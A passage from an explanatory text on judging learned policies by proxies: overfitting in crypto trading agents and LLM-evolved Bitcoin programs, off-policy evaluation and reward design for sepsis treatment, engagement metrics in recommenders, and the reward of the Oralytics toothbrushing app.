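| 2 and 4 | B | 4 | 4 | 2nd |
| 3 and 4 | D | 11 | −5 | 4th |

The winner ranks below the median in five of the six splits, so the probability of overfitting is 83%. If all the strategies were pure noise, it would be about 50% on average. The 83% describes the process of picking a winner from this set, not the chance that strategy B, which has the highest total, is worthless.

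The result also depends on which strategies are in the set. Suppose the designer adds four that lose 10 in every period. These are never selected, but they fill the bottom four places in every test, so a selected strategy that used to rank last out of four now ranks fourth out of eight, which is above the median. The probability of overfitting therefore falls from 83% to zero, even though the designer would pick the same strategies as before. The selected strategy can also lose money when the probability is low, since the best of several bad strategies can rank first in every period.

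### Ten cryptocurrencies in a falling market

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (Gort, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used this probability to decide which trained agents to reject. The agents traded ten cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and Ether, every five minutes. Their reward was the change in the portfolio's value minus a 0.3% fee on each trade. At that rate, buying and selling the whole portfolio once a day would cost 29% of its value over the two-month test.

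Gort and colleagues used prices from 2 February to 30 April 2022 for training and validation, and from 1 May to 27 June for the test. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, because 50 random draws have a 92% chance of including at least one of the best 5%. Three methods used PPO. One validated it on a single later period, one with ordinary cross-validation, and one with the ten combinatorial splits described above. The other two methods used the combinatorial splits with different learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC. They then calculated the probability of overfitting for each method and rejected any agent whose probability was 10% or more.

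| Method | Probability of overfitting | Decision | Return in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary cross-validation | 7.9% | Accept | −55.5% |
| PPO, combinatorial | 8.0% | Accept | −35.0% |
| TD3, combinatorial | 9.6% | Accept | −59.1% |
| PPO, single validation period | 17.5% | Reject | −49.4% |
| SAC, combinatorial | 21.3% | Reject | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of all ten coins | – | – | −47.8% |
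| Market index | – | – | −50.8% |

Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earned higher returns, but the table gives little support for this. Every agent lost money, and the agent with the lowest probability of overfitting lost more than one of the agents they rejected. The two lowest probabilities are almost identical, but the returns differ by more than 20 percentage points, so overfitting as measured here cannot explain why one PPO agent did so much better. If the five returns were shuffled at random, they would match the order of the probabilities at least this well about 24% of the time.

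The agents also used a selling threshold that no trader could have known on 1 May. They sold everything when an index of cryptocurrency volatility rose above 90.1. Gort and colleagues set that threshold by averaging the index over two crashes during the test period, in May and June. Even with this advantage, four of the five agents did worse than holding equal amounts of the ten coins.

The probabilities are hard to interpret. Before calculating them, the researchers averaged each setting's returns across the ten validation sets, which blends the different periods that the method is supposed to compare. One of the five learning rates they tried was also 1,500 times smaller than the next smallest. Agents that barely learned could have made the winners look consistent, as the four losing strategies did in the example. Gort and colleagues also treat the 10% threshold as the chance of wrongly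 rejecting a sound agent, but a cut-off on this measure does not control that chance. The course text *Backtesting and Validation* attributes a 5% threshold to Bailey and colleagues, which all five agents would fail.

Overfitting may not have been the main problem. The search chose a discount factor of 0.95 for TD3 and for the best PPO agent. With five-minute steps, a profit one day ahead counts for less than a millionth of an immediate one, so these agents were not really trained to maximise two-month profit. They also trained on less than three months of prices and were then tested on a period with two crashes. The study shows how to calculate a probability of overfitting for trading agents, but five results from one falling market cannot show that this probability predicts returns.

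### Language models searching for Bitcoin strategies

*MadEvolve* tests selection on a much larger scale, using a search rather than reinforcement learning. Language models rewrite parts of a trading program, a backtest on 2024 Bitcoin prices gives each version a noisy score, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Kvasiuk and colleagues then tested the best versions on prices from 1 January to 10 October 2025, which the search had not used.

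The original program predicts price changes from three averages of recent returns, then chooses a target position and places an order at a set price. The profits for both years are net of fees and estimated market impact.

| What the models could change | Versions tried | Profit, 2024 | Profit, 2025 | Sharpe ratio, 2024 | Sharpe ratio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original program) | – | $83,000 | $47,000 | 4.81 | 3.82 |
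| Target position | 990 | $533,000 | $271,000 | 4.83 | 4.45 |
| Order placement | 997 | $2,238,000 | $1,205,000 | 6.49 | 5.12 |
| Both | 1,059 | $973,000 | $473,000 | 6.51 | 5.11 |
| Both, plus the forecast | 743 | $1,855,000 | $724,000 | 8.85 | 5.65 |

The programs found by the first three searches earned 49% to 54% as much profit in 2025 as in 2024. The original program earned only 57% as much, partly because the second period was shorter, so these drops are weaker evidence of overfitting than they would be alone. The program found by the search that could also change the forecast earned 39% as much, which is stronger evidence. At one point in that search, the version that did best on 2024 prices would have lost money in 2025, though a later version replaced it.

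Much of the extra profit came from trading larger amounts. Kvasiuk and colleagues estimated what the original program would have earned at each new program's trading volume, and found that the new programs earned 1.2 to 2.9 times as much in 2025. But that volume may not be the best one for the original. By the paper's impact formula, trading about 17 times as much would have maximised the original program's 2024 profit, at around $550,000, and would have earned about $400,000 in 2025. The search over target positions did worse than this in both years. Limits on position size might have prevented such a large increase, but a designer should try changing the trade size alone before crediting a search with a better strategy. The order-placement search clearly passes this test, earning three times as much as the scaled-up original in 2025.

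#### Better forecasts, lower profits

In a separate experiment, the search improved only the forecast, and its score measured predictive accuracy instead of profit. R², a measure of predictive accuracy, is the share of the variation in returns that a forecast explains. Kvasiuk and colleagues also gave a similar task to Claude Code, a general coding agent, but limited it to ten inputs with little overlap.

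| Forecast | R², 2024 | R², 2025 | 2025 profit, original settings | 2025 profit, retuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 3 inputs | 0.0021 | 0.0017 | $47,000 | $103,000 |
| MadEvolve, 77 inputs | 0.0043 | 0.0034 | $28,000 | $160,000 |
| Claude Code, 10 inputs | 0.0105 | 0.0091 | −$27,000 | $235,000 |

Both new forecasts remained more accurate in 2025, so the gain in accuracy was not just overfitting. But both reduced profit under the original trading settings. Their signals were about five times as large, and the old rules for sizing positions did not suit them. Accuracy stopped being a good proxy for profit when the scale of the forecast changed.

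Retuning eight trading settings on 2024 prices reversed the ranking of the two forecasts. MadEvolve's forecast then earned $731,000 in 2024 but only $160,000 in 2025. After retuning, both forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 4.15 in 2025, but MadEvolve's largest loss from a peak was five times the original's.

#### Was it luck?

Kvasiuk and colleagues compare the last search in the first table with a simple model of luck. They suppose that every version has the same expected profit as the original, $82,600, and that chance varies it with a standard deviation of $17,200. The best of K versions should then earn at most about

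82,600 + 17,200 × √(2 ln K)

on average. For K = 335, this is about $141,000. The actual winner earned $1.85 million, which is 103 standard deviations above the original program. In 2025 it was 45 standard deviations above. They conclude that luck cannot explain the result.

This comparison greatly overstates the evidence because it assumes that every version trades as much as the original. Trading more increases both profit and its random variation. The Sharpe ratio avoids this problem, since doubling every position leaves it unchanged apart from impact costs. Over one year its standard error is about 1, so the same formula gives a limit of 4.81 + 3.41, or 8.22, for the best of 335 versions. The winner's ratio of 8.85 is slightly above that. A search that builds on its own successes can also accumulate lucky changes, unlike independent draws. In 2025 the winner's ratio was 1.83 higher than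 the original's, or about 1.6 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty. This is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but far weaker than a gap of 45 standard deviations would be.

The original program's results raise a more basic doubt about whether the simulated market is realistic. A rule based on three simple averages earned Sharpe ratios of 4.81 and 3.82 after costs, which would be extraordinary in a real market. Kvasiuk and colleagues explain that their prices combine several exchanges and contain patterns that do not exist on any single exchange. Their simulator also fills every order completely whenever the price passes the order's limit. These errors affect 2024 and 2025 alike, so a program that exploits them passes the out-of-sample test. Wong and Campajola could rule out such errors in their brokerage study only because they had an exact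 model of the market.

Only live trading would show whether a corrected backtest predicts real profits. Kvasiuk and colleagues leave live trading to future work, and Saidd proposes moving gradually from simulation to small trials with real money. If the best Bitcoin program's true Sharpe ratio were 5.65, a seven-week trial should be enough to put its profit about two standard errors above zero, compared with four years for a strategy with a true ratio of 1.

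## Treatment policies tested on hospital records

Hospitals cannot try untested doses on patients the way trading firms try strategies with small sums of money. Researchers therefore train treatment policies on records of past care and use similar records to estimate how well the policies would work. These records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received, whereas a price history shows roughly what any small trade would have earned.

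Most of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. Too much fluid can fill the lungs, and high doses of vasopressors can harm the heart. Researchers usually take intensive-care records from MIMIC, a public database from a Boston hospital, and divide each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, the state summarises the patient's measurements, and the action combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 possible actions.

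### Three rewards for sepsis

The simplest reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues used it in 2018 for the AI Clinician, the best-known sepsis agent. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, consider this kind of reward less prone to misspecification than more complicated ones, but it is very noisy because a strong patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite excellent treatment. If two doses have the same underlying death rate of 21% and 100 patients receive each, chance alone gives the difference between the observed death rates a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points. The reward also leaves out treatment costs, length of stay and the health of survivors.

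In *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, Nanayakkara (2022) found another sign of trouble in an agent trained only on survival and death. Even in the 24 hours before patients died, the agent's median estimate of their prospects was more than three quarters of the way up its scale. The agent could still have ranked treatments correctly, as Nanayakkara notes, but few doctors would trust it.

Other researchers give a reward at every step. In 2017, Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues used the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. Their reward penalised high scores, rises in the score and rises in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. At the last step, it added 15 points if the patient survived and subtracted 15 if the patient died.

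The lactate term uses tanh, which compresses large changes, so a sudden rise and a gradual fall of the same size do not cancel. Before weighting, a sudden rise of 4 units subtracts 1.00 from the reward, while four separate falls of 1 unit add 3.05 in total. A patient who deteriorates quickly and recovers slowly therefore receives a higher reward than one whose lactate never changes. The SOFA score is also flawed as a reward because it counts vasopressor treatment as a sign of failing circulation, so starting the drug raises the score even if the patient's condition has not changed.

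Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to predict death from the patient's current measurements. If f is the predicted probability of death, the reward for a step is the fall in its log-odds:

reward = ln(f / (1 − f)) before − ln(f / (1 − f)) after

A fall in predicted risk of death from 20% to 10% earns a reward of 0.81, and a fall from 2% to 1% earns 0.70. The rewards are almost equal, although the first change would save ten times as many lives. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the total fall in log-odds between the first and last measurements, so a patient who dies soon after a reassuring set of readings counts as a success.

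Riachi and colleagues point out that the predictor also learned patients' outcomes under past care. They cite a well-known pneumonia study in which patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors sent them to intensive care. A predictor trained on those records associates asthma with low risk. If a new policy relied on that prediction and gave these patients less care, the prediction would become false.

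Peng and colleagues chose predicted risk partly because they could not reliably evaluate their policies on deaths. Predicted risk makes the statistics easier, but it tracks whether patients' measurements come to resemble those of past survivors rather than whether the patients survive.

The choice of reward changes the doses an agent recommends. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) started with a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death, then added a reward for lowering predicted risk. The average recommended fluid volume fell from 485 to 419 millilitres per four-hour step, and the share of clinicians' actions that the agent rejected fell from 69.9% to 64.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the new reward may be closer to what clinicians are trying to achieve. That is plausible, but these results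 do not show that patients would do better.

### Estimating a policy's value from other people's decisions

In the simulated glucose task, researchers could run a new policy and watch the patient's blood sugar. With hospital records, they need off-policy evaluation. The basic method, importance weighting, gives more weight to records in which clinicians happened to act as the new policy would. For a stay with several decisions, the weight is a product over the steps:

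weight = product of (new policy's probability of the action / clinicians' probability of the action)

The estimated value of the new policy is the average of weight × return over the records. This estimate is right on average if the clinicians' probabilities are correct and the clinicians sometimes take every action that the new policy might take, but it can be extremely noisy.

Suppose the new policy always recommends one particular dose, and clinicians give that dose 30% of the time at each of ten steps. The chance that a record matches the policy at all ten steps is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. A dataset of 17,000 records, a typical size for these studies, would contain 0.1 matching records on average. About nine times in ten, no record matches and the estimate is zero. If one record does match, its weight is about 169,000. If that patient survives, for a reward of 100, the estimated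 value is 169,000 × 100 / 17,000, or about 1,000, even though no policy's true value can exceed 100.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This keeps the estimate between −100 and 100, but in the example it would equal the outcome of a single patient. Researchers therefore also report an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

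Four records with weights of 8, 1, 1 and 0 have an effective sample size of 100/66, or about 1.5.

Researchers also have to estimate the clinicians' probabilities from the same records, which is another source of error. Riachi and colleagues describe a study of blood tests that compared clinicians with a policy that ordered each test at random 1% of the time. Clinicians ordered tests more often, yet the random policy scored higher on information gained. Riachi and colleagues suspect that the study underestimated how often clinicians order tests.

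Doubly robust estimates combine importance weighting with a model that predicts outcomes. For a single decision, the estimate for each patient is

model's value for the new policy + weight × (actual outcome − model's prediction for the action taken)

Suppose survival scores 100 and death scores −100, and the model predicts a value of 60 for the recommended dose. If 70% of patients who receive that dose survive, its true value is 70 − 30 = 40, so their outcomes average 20 below the prediction. Clinicians give the dose 30% of the time, so each patient who received it has a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Averaged over all patients, the weighted correction is 0.3 × 3.33 × (−20) = −20, which lowers the estimate from 60 to 40. If the model is right, the correction averages zero even when the weights are wrong. The estimate is therefore correct on average if either the model or the clinicians'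 probabilities are right. For longer stays, the same correction applies at each step. When few records match the policy, there is little data for correcting the model.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that these methods can fail badly. They trained a sepsis agent on 80% of the records and tested it on the other 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of those patients had a non-zero weight. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so the estimate depended on a few unusually short stays. Even with a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight.

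A policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher on one of the weighted estimates than every other policy tested, including the doctors' own. The only patients whose care matched this policy throughout were those who had never needed treatment.

Estimates from a model alone were smoother but far too optimistic. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a death rate of 21%, the doctors' policy should have a value of about 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or 30. If every patient survived a stay of average length, the value would be about 51. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave in roughly half the usual time.

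### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician by grouping patients' measurements into 750 states. According to Riachi and colleagues, Komorowski's team trained a policy for each of 500 groupings and kept the one with the highest lower 95% confidence bound on its estimated value. The chosen policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues estimated that it had a higher value than the clinicians' policy and reported that, in a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

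Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's five authors, had already explained why that last comparison is weak evidence. They plotted mortality against the gap between the actual dose and the dose their agent recommended, and found the expected U shape, where mortality was lowest when the two doses agreed. The same plots for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable.

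The never-treat curve shows only that sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. The other curves resemble it because of how the researchers divided doses into levels. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so three of the four non-zero levels lie close to zero on the plot. Almost any policy therefore seems to recommend almost no treatment, except where it chooses the top level.

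Gottesman and colleagues also found that their agent tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the agent had no examples of what happens without treatment, it overrated an option that doctors had good reason to avoid. In another experiment, an agent that could only decide when to put patients on a breathing tube did so too often. The overuse disappeared when the researchers let it choose fluids and vasopressors as well.

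The recommendations also depended heavily on chance. The researchers grouped patients into 100 states, trained an agent, and repeated the process with different random starting points for the grouping algorithm. The new agents agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. An agent whose advice depends this much on an arbitrary starting point has probably not found the best treatment for each patient, even if its estimated value is high.

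### How medR measured a better reward

The 2026 paper *medR*, which uses language models to write medical rewards, argues that rewarding stable physiology works better than rewarding survival alone. *medR* tests this on sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. Its reward has the form

reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − cost of treatment

where Φ is higher when vital signs and lab results are close to healthy values. It counts old measurements less and shrinks over time, halving every 48 hours in the paper's sepsis example.

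The table compares policies trained with a reward based only on survival or death, an existing step-by-step reward, and *medR*'s reward as written by GPT-4. Agreement is the share of steps, among patients who survived, on which a policy chose the same action as the clinicians. Value is a weighted importance-sampling estimate, and less negative values are better.

| Task and measure | Survival only | Existing step-by-step reward | *medR* | Clinicians |
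|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, agreement | 25.4% | 27.5% | 27.7% | – |
| Ventilation, agreement | 19.8% | 21.2% | 24.2% | – |
| Dialysis dose, agreement | 50.8% | 54.6% | 66.4% | – |
| Sepsis, value | −45.3 | −13.1 | −12.4 | −54.5 |
| Ventilation, value | −31.1 | −25.0 | −19.0 | −56.9 |
| Dialysis, value | −35.0 | −39.0 | −34.7 | −87.6 |

Neither measure shows that patients would live longer. An agent could reach 100% agreement by copying clinicians exactly, and survivors may have done well because they were less ill. The value estimate uses a reward function written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, rather than a count of deaths. If that function also rewards stable vital signs, policies trained to stabilise vital signs have an obvious advantage.

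The two measures also conflict. The agreement measure uses clinicians' choices as the standard, but the value estimate ranks clinicians below every trained policy in all three tasks. On dialysis, the survival-only reward scored better than the step-by-step one and about the same as *medR*, with wide confidence intervals. The results show that survival-only training produces different policies that do worse on a score built from another reward, but not that survival is the wrong thing to reward.

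A more basic problem with *medR*'s own reward is that its Φ terms cancel except at the start and end of a stay, as in any potential-based shaping. If Φ were zero at the end of every stay, as the shaping theorem requires, only the penalty for treatment would matter and the best policy would be never to treat. If Φ is not zero there, the agent is rewarded for the patient's final condition, but less so the longer the stay. With a discount factor of 0.99 and hourly steps, a healthy final state after 72 hours counts for about 48% as much as the same state would at the start. This may partly explain why *medR*'s policies gave lower doses than policies trained on hand-written rewards.

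### Keeping to treatments that clinicians have tried

An agent that learns from fixed records cannot try a dose and find that it had overestimated the benefit, so researchers usually keep its choices close to those of clinicians. Peng and colleagues barred any action that clinicians had chosen less than 1% of the time for the 300 most similar patient states. This removes the most unusual recommendations, but a policy can still consistently choose an action that clinicians chose in only 1% of similar cases.

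Another policy copied only the treatments of similar patients who survived. It recommended no treatment about twice as often as clinicians did, probably because the survivors had been healthier to begin with. Copying successful cases therefore reintroduces the bias that made a policy of never treating patients look best.

During training, batch-constrained Q-learning picks the highest-valued action in the next state only from actions whose estimated probability under the clinicians' policy is above a threshold. This stops an inflated value for a rare dose from raising the value estimates for earlier decisions.

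Pessimism ranks options by a cautious estimate of their value and is more gradual than a ban. Suppose 320 of 400 patients survived on one dose, and all four patients survived on another. The second dose has the higher survival rate, but the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is about 51%, compared with 76% for the first, so a pessimistic agent chooses the first. Komorowski and colleagues applied the same idea to whole policies. They chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound out of 500, although that bound may still be high partly by luck.

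Liu and colleagues give clinicians a range of options instead of a single dose. They retrained their agent on 100 random resamplings of the patients, then labelled each dose as acceptable, significantly worse than the agent's choice, or never observed in similar patients. The last label is useful because it shows doctors where the agent has no evidence. The claim that 69.9% of clinicians' actions were worse "with 99% confidence" is much less reliable. Their test treats the 100 resamplings as independent evidence, so running more of them would make even a tiny difference statistically significant.

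Russell Jeter and colleagues made another criticism of the AI Clinician in 2019, arguing that its four-hour steps were too coarse to capture rapid changes in a patient's condition. Sun and Tang (2025) examined this criticism in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, using batch-constrained learning to train agents with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value is roughly its survival rate in per cent, and the clinicians' value was 94.09.

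To avoid weights of zero, they evaluated a softened version of each policy that follows the agent 90% of the time and the clinicians' usual pattern otherwise. In the ten-step example above, softening would raise the equivalent number of matching records only from 0.1 to about 0.4. Real patients often receive the same treatment for hours, so a policy can match their records more easily than in that example. Even so, effective sample sizes on validation data reached only about 80 with one-hour steps, compared with more than 350 with eight-hour steps. Shorter steps describe the patient more accurately but give the policy more chances to differ from the record.

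Candidate policies with small effective sample sizes had estimated values close to 100, and the estimates fell as the effective sample size grew. A researcher who picked the policy with the highest estimate would therefore tend to pick the one whose estimate was least reliable. Sun and Tang avoided this by requiring a minimum effective sample size, though they set it by hand.

They conclude that policies with one- and two-hour steps performed best overall, but the differences are small. They tested their more stable kind of policy in 16 combinations of training and evaluation step sizes, and in 15 the 95% interval for the policy's value included the clinicians' value of 94.09. The learned doses still differed substantially from those clinicians gave. The study is good evidence that step size affects both the policy and its evaluation, but it does not establish that any of these policies would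 save lives.

### Reasons that nobody recorded

All these remedies assume that the records contain whatever influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose doctors can see at the bedside that some patients are sicker than others, but the measurements in the database look the same. These invented figures show what could happen:

| Patients | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
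| Sicker | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Less sick | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

Treatment lowers the death rate in both groups, but an agent that sees only the bottom row learns to withhold it. Pessimism about options with few records does not help, because both options have 100. A million more records would only make the agent more certain of the wrong policy. Data from another hospital would probably show the same pattern, since doctors there also treat sicker patients more aggressively.

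Liu and colleagues found this bias against treatment when they grouped patients with and without septic shock into the same states. They reduced it by giving more weight to measurements associated with treatments and outcomes, which better separated the two groups of patients. This works only if the records contain the information that distinguishes the patients. They may not include a doctor's impression of a patient, a family's wishes or a treatment given before admission.

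Michael Oberst and David Sontag tested the problem in 2019 with a simple sepsis simulator, as Riachi and colleagues describe. They generated 1,000 patient records under a nearly optimal policy, then hid each patient's blood sugar and diabetes status from the learning algorithm, which could choose only actions seen in the data. Importance weighting and a model of the simulated patients both predicted that the new policy would do well, but it did badly in the simulator. In one case, it stopped treating a patient whose visible signs were normal but whose blood sugar was dangerously low. When the researchers gave the algorithm the hidden information, importance weighting on new records estimated the policy's performance much more accurately, though the model still overestimated it.

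### From vasopressin records to trials

The most prominent recent study, OVISS (*JAMA*, 2025), concerns a single decision, when to add vasopressin for patients in septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained and tested an agent on records from more than 14,000 patients, and estimated that following it would multiply the odds of death by 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). According to the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the agent favoured starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice.

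Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC's of AI*, use OVISS to show clinicians how to appraise such work. They praise its tests on three other sets of records, including one from a separate health system. Those tests make it less likely that the agent fitted chance patterns at one hospital. However, they point out that researchers cannot reliably identify septic shock under the current definition in two of the databases.

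Murray and colleagues also question the reward, which deducts 20 points for a death and gives 1 point for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose. More than 20 reductions could outweigh a death. This is a particular concern because vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine. The review *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* notes that two large randomised trials, VASST and VANISH, confirmed that effect but found no overall reduction in mortality. The agent could therefore earn points for an effect that does not necessarily save lives. OVISS included a test with all parts of the reward weighted equally, but that gave death even less weight. Murray and colleagues would prefer a test in which the smaller rewards could never add up to more than the penalty for death.

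The simple rules OVISS used for comparison were also weak. One started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, although guidelines suggest 0.25 to 0.5. If starting at 0.25 did as well as the agent, the benefit would come from starting earlier rather than from tailoring the timing to each patient.

The records left out important influences on survival, such as whether the patient received the right antibiotics promptly and whether doctors had dealt with the source of the infection. Researchers can calculate how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to explain a result. When deaths are common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about √0.81, or 0.90. Writing R for 1/0.90, or 1.11, the calculation is

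E-value = R + √(R(R − 1)) = 1.46

An unrecorded factor could account for the whole benefit of early vasopressin if it were associated with both early vasopressin and survival by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. Risk ratios of 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect. Prompt antibiotics could plausibly be such a factor, since a team that gives one treatment quickly may do the same with others.

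OVISS does not report using the agent to guide care. Murray and colleagues think off-policy evaluation can suggest hypotheses but cannot replace a prospective study. Randomisation solves the problem of unrecorded reasons for treatment because it assigns treatments by chance.

Recent trials have tested general treatment strategies related to what these agents recommend. In *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients to less fluid with earlier vasopressors or to more fluid with later vasopressors. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6% of patients in the earlier-vasopressor group and 5.0% in the other group. The result does not support a general shift towards earlier vasopressors to get patients home sooner. It does not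 rule out an agent that could identify which patients benefit, because gains for some patients and losses for others can average to zero.

The VASSPR trial addresses the timing of vasopressin more directly. Its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes two strategies, starting the drug when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute or waiting until 0.4. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* page lists 2,050 participants, with the main data due by July 2026 and the study ending in December 2027. If patients do no better with the lower threshold, it will seem much more likely that the benefit OVISS estimated came from unrecorded differences in care. If they do better, a further trial would still have to compare the agent with the simple rule of starting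 at 0.1.

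## Deployed systems and field trials

A trial of vasopressin timing takes years, but a company that runs a website can randomly assign a new policy to thousands of users and compare the results within days. Randomisation deals with unrecorded differences between the groups, but it does not help if the company judges the policies by the wrong measure.

### Clicks, watch time and stated preferences

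Few people rate what they watch, but a video service can record every click. Suppose it shows each of two videos to 1,000 people. The first has a misleading title, so 100 people click and each leaves after 30 seconds. Only 40 click on the second, but they each watch for five minutes. The first video gets more clicks but only a quarter of the second's viewing time.

YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012. Cristos Goodrow, one of its engineering executives, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time is also a flawed measure, because a video that answers a question in its ninth minute scores higher than one that answers it at once. YouTube therefore also surveys viewers and counts their watch time as "valued" only if they give the video four or five stars. For viewers it did not survey, it predicts the answers with a reward model, which has the usual weaknesses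 of such models.

Most ranking systems sort items by predicted engagement rather than using reinforcement learning. They predict how likely a user is to like, share or reply to each item, multiply each probability by a weight, and add the results. The weights serve the same purpose as a reward function and can be wrong in the same ways. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5, or 27 times as much. Counting only likes and replies, a post with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply would score 0.039, while a post with a 1% chance of each would score 0.14. Angry and grateful replies had the same weight, although reports and requests to see less of something carried large penalties.

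A recommendation system trained by reinforcement learning also counts what users do later. It might recommend a dull first episode because people who watch it go on to watch the whole series. It can also raise its return by changing people's tastes, which a system that scores one item at a time can do only by accident. Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described such a system for YouTube in 2019 and reported that it increased viewing time in live experiments. The increase shows that the method optimised its proxy better, but not that viewers were happier.

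Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preferences in a preregistered study published in 2025. In February 2023, they asked about 800 Twitter users to rate posts the ranking algorithm had chosen for them and the most recent posts from accounts they followed. Anger appeared in 62% of the political posts the algorithm chose and 52% of the recent ones. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% and 38%, respectively. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

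The researchers also reranked the posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility but may also have shown people more posts they already agreed with. Stated preferences are also a proxy, and a quick rating cannot measure whether someone is better informed a month later.

A chronological feed is not a neutral standard either. Andrew Guess and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political polarisation did not detectably change. The evidence that engagement is a poor proxy is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

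### A reward for brushing teeth

Oralytics is a phone app that sends people messages encouraging them to brush their teeth. Its field trial is one of the best documented for a learned policy, because the app's designers published their reward, their tests of it and much of what went wrong afterwards.

Twice a day, the algorithm chooses whether to send a message. An electric toothbrush then measures the result. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define the score for each session as

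brushing score = min(seconds of brushing − seconds of excessive pressure, 180)

The cap on rewarded brushing time stops the algorithm from encouraging ever longer sessions, but the score still rewards a third minute when dentists recommend two. The score leaves out how evenly people brush because the toothbrush recorded this in only about 82% of sessions in a pilot study. Two minutes spent only on the front teeth would therefore score the same as two minutes spread across all the teeth.

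Messages also have a delayed cost, since people who receive too many may start ignoring them. A full reinforcement learning algorithm could try to learn this, but each participant would provide only 140 noisy decisions. The designers instead used a contextual bandit, a simpler method that learns which action gives the best immediate reward in each situation. They made up for its short horizon by subtracting a cost whenever it sent a message to somebody who had recently had many. The cost depends on averages over the previous 14 decisions, with the latest counting for 11% and the oldest for 4%. With the settings that the designers planned to use in 2022, it would be:

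| Average brushing score | Recent messages, as a share of opportunities | Cost of another message |
|---|---|---|
| 111 or less | Up to 80% | 0 |
| 111 or less | Over 80% | 100 |
| Over 111 | Up to 50% | 0 |
| Over 111 | 50% to 80% | 100 |
| Over 111 | Over 80% | 200 |

With a penalty of 100 points, a message is worth sending only if it is expected to add more than 100 points to the next brushing score. With a penalty of 200, no message is worth sending, because a session can score at most 180. The designers still judged the algorithm by the brushing score alone, which kept the evaluation metric separate from the reward used for learning, as Booth and colleagues recommend.

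To choose the penalties, Trella and colleagues simulated trials with 72 users. They based these users on the records of 13 real people, none of whom had received any messages, so they had to invent how people would respond. They assumed that once a user had received too many messages, further messages would lose 20%, 50% or all of their effect for at least a week. They tried a range of penalties and averaged the results for each over 100 simulated trials. Having no penalty gave the worst brushing scores under all three assumptions.

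That result was nearly inevitable, because the simulated users tired of messages at exactly the thresholds that triggered the cost. The test therefore showed only that the cost helps if people behave as the designers expected. The test still helped the designers choose the size of the cost, because a value that worked reasonably well under all three assumptions was safer than one tuned to only one.

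### What the toothbrushing trial found

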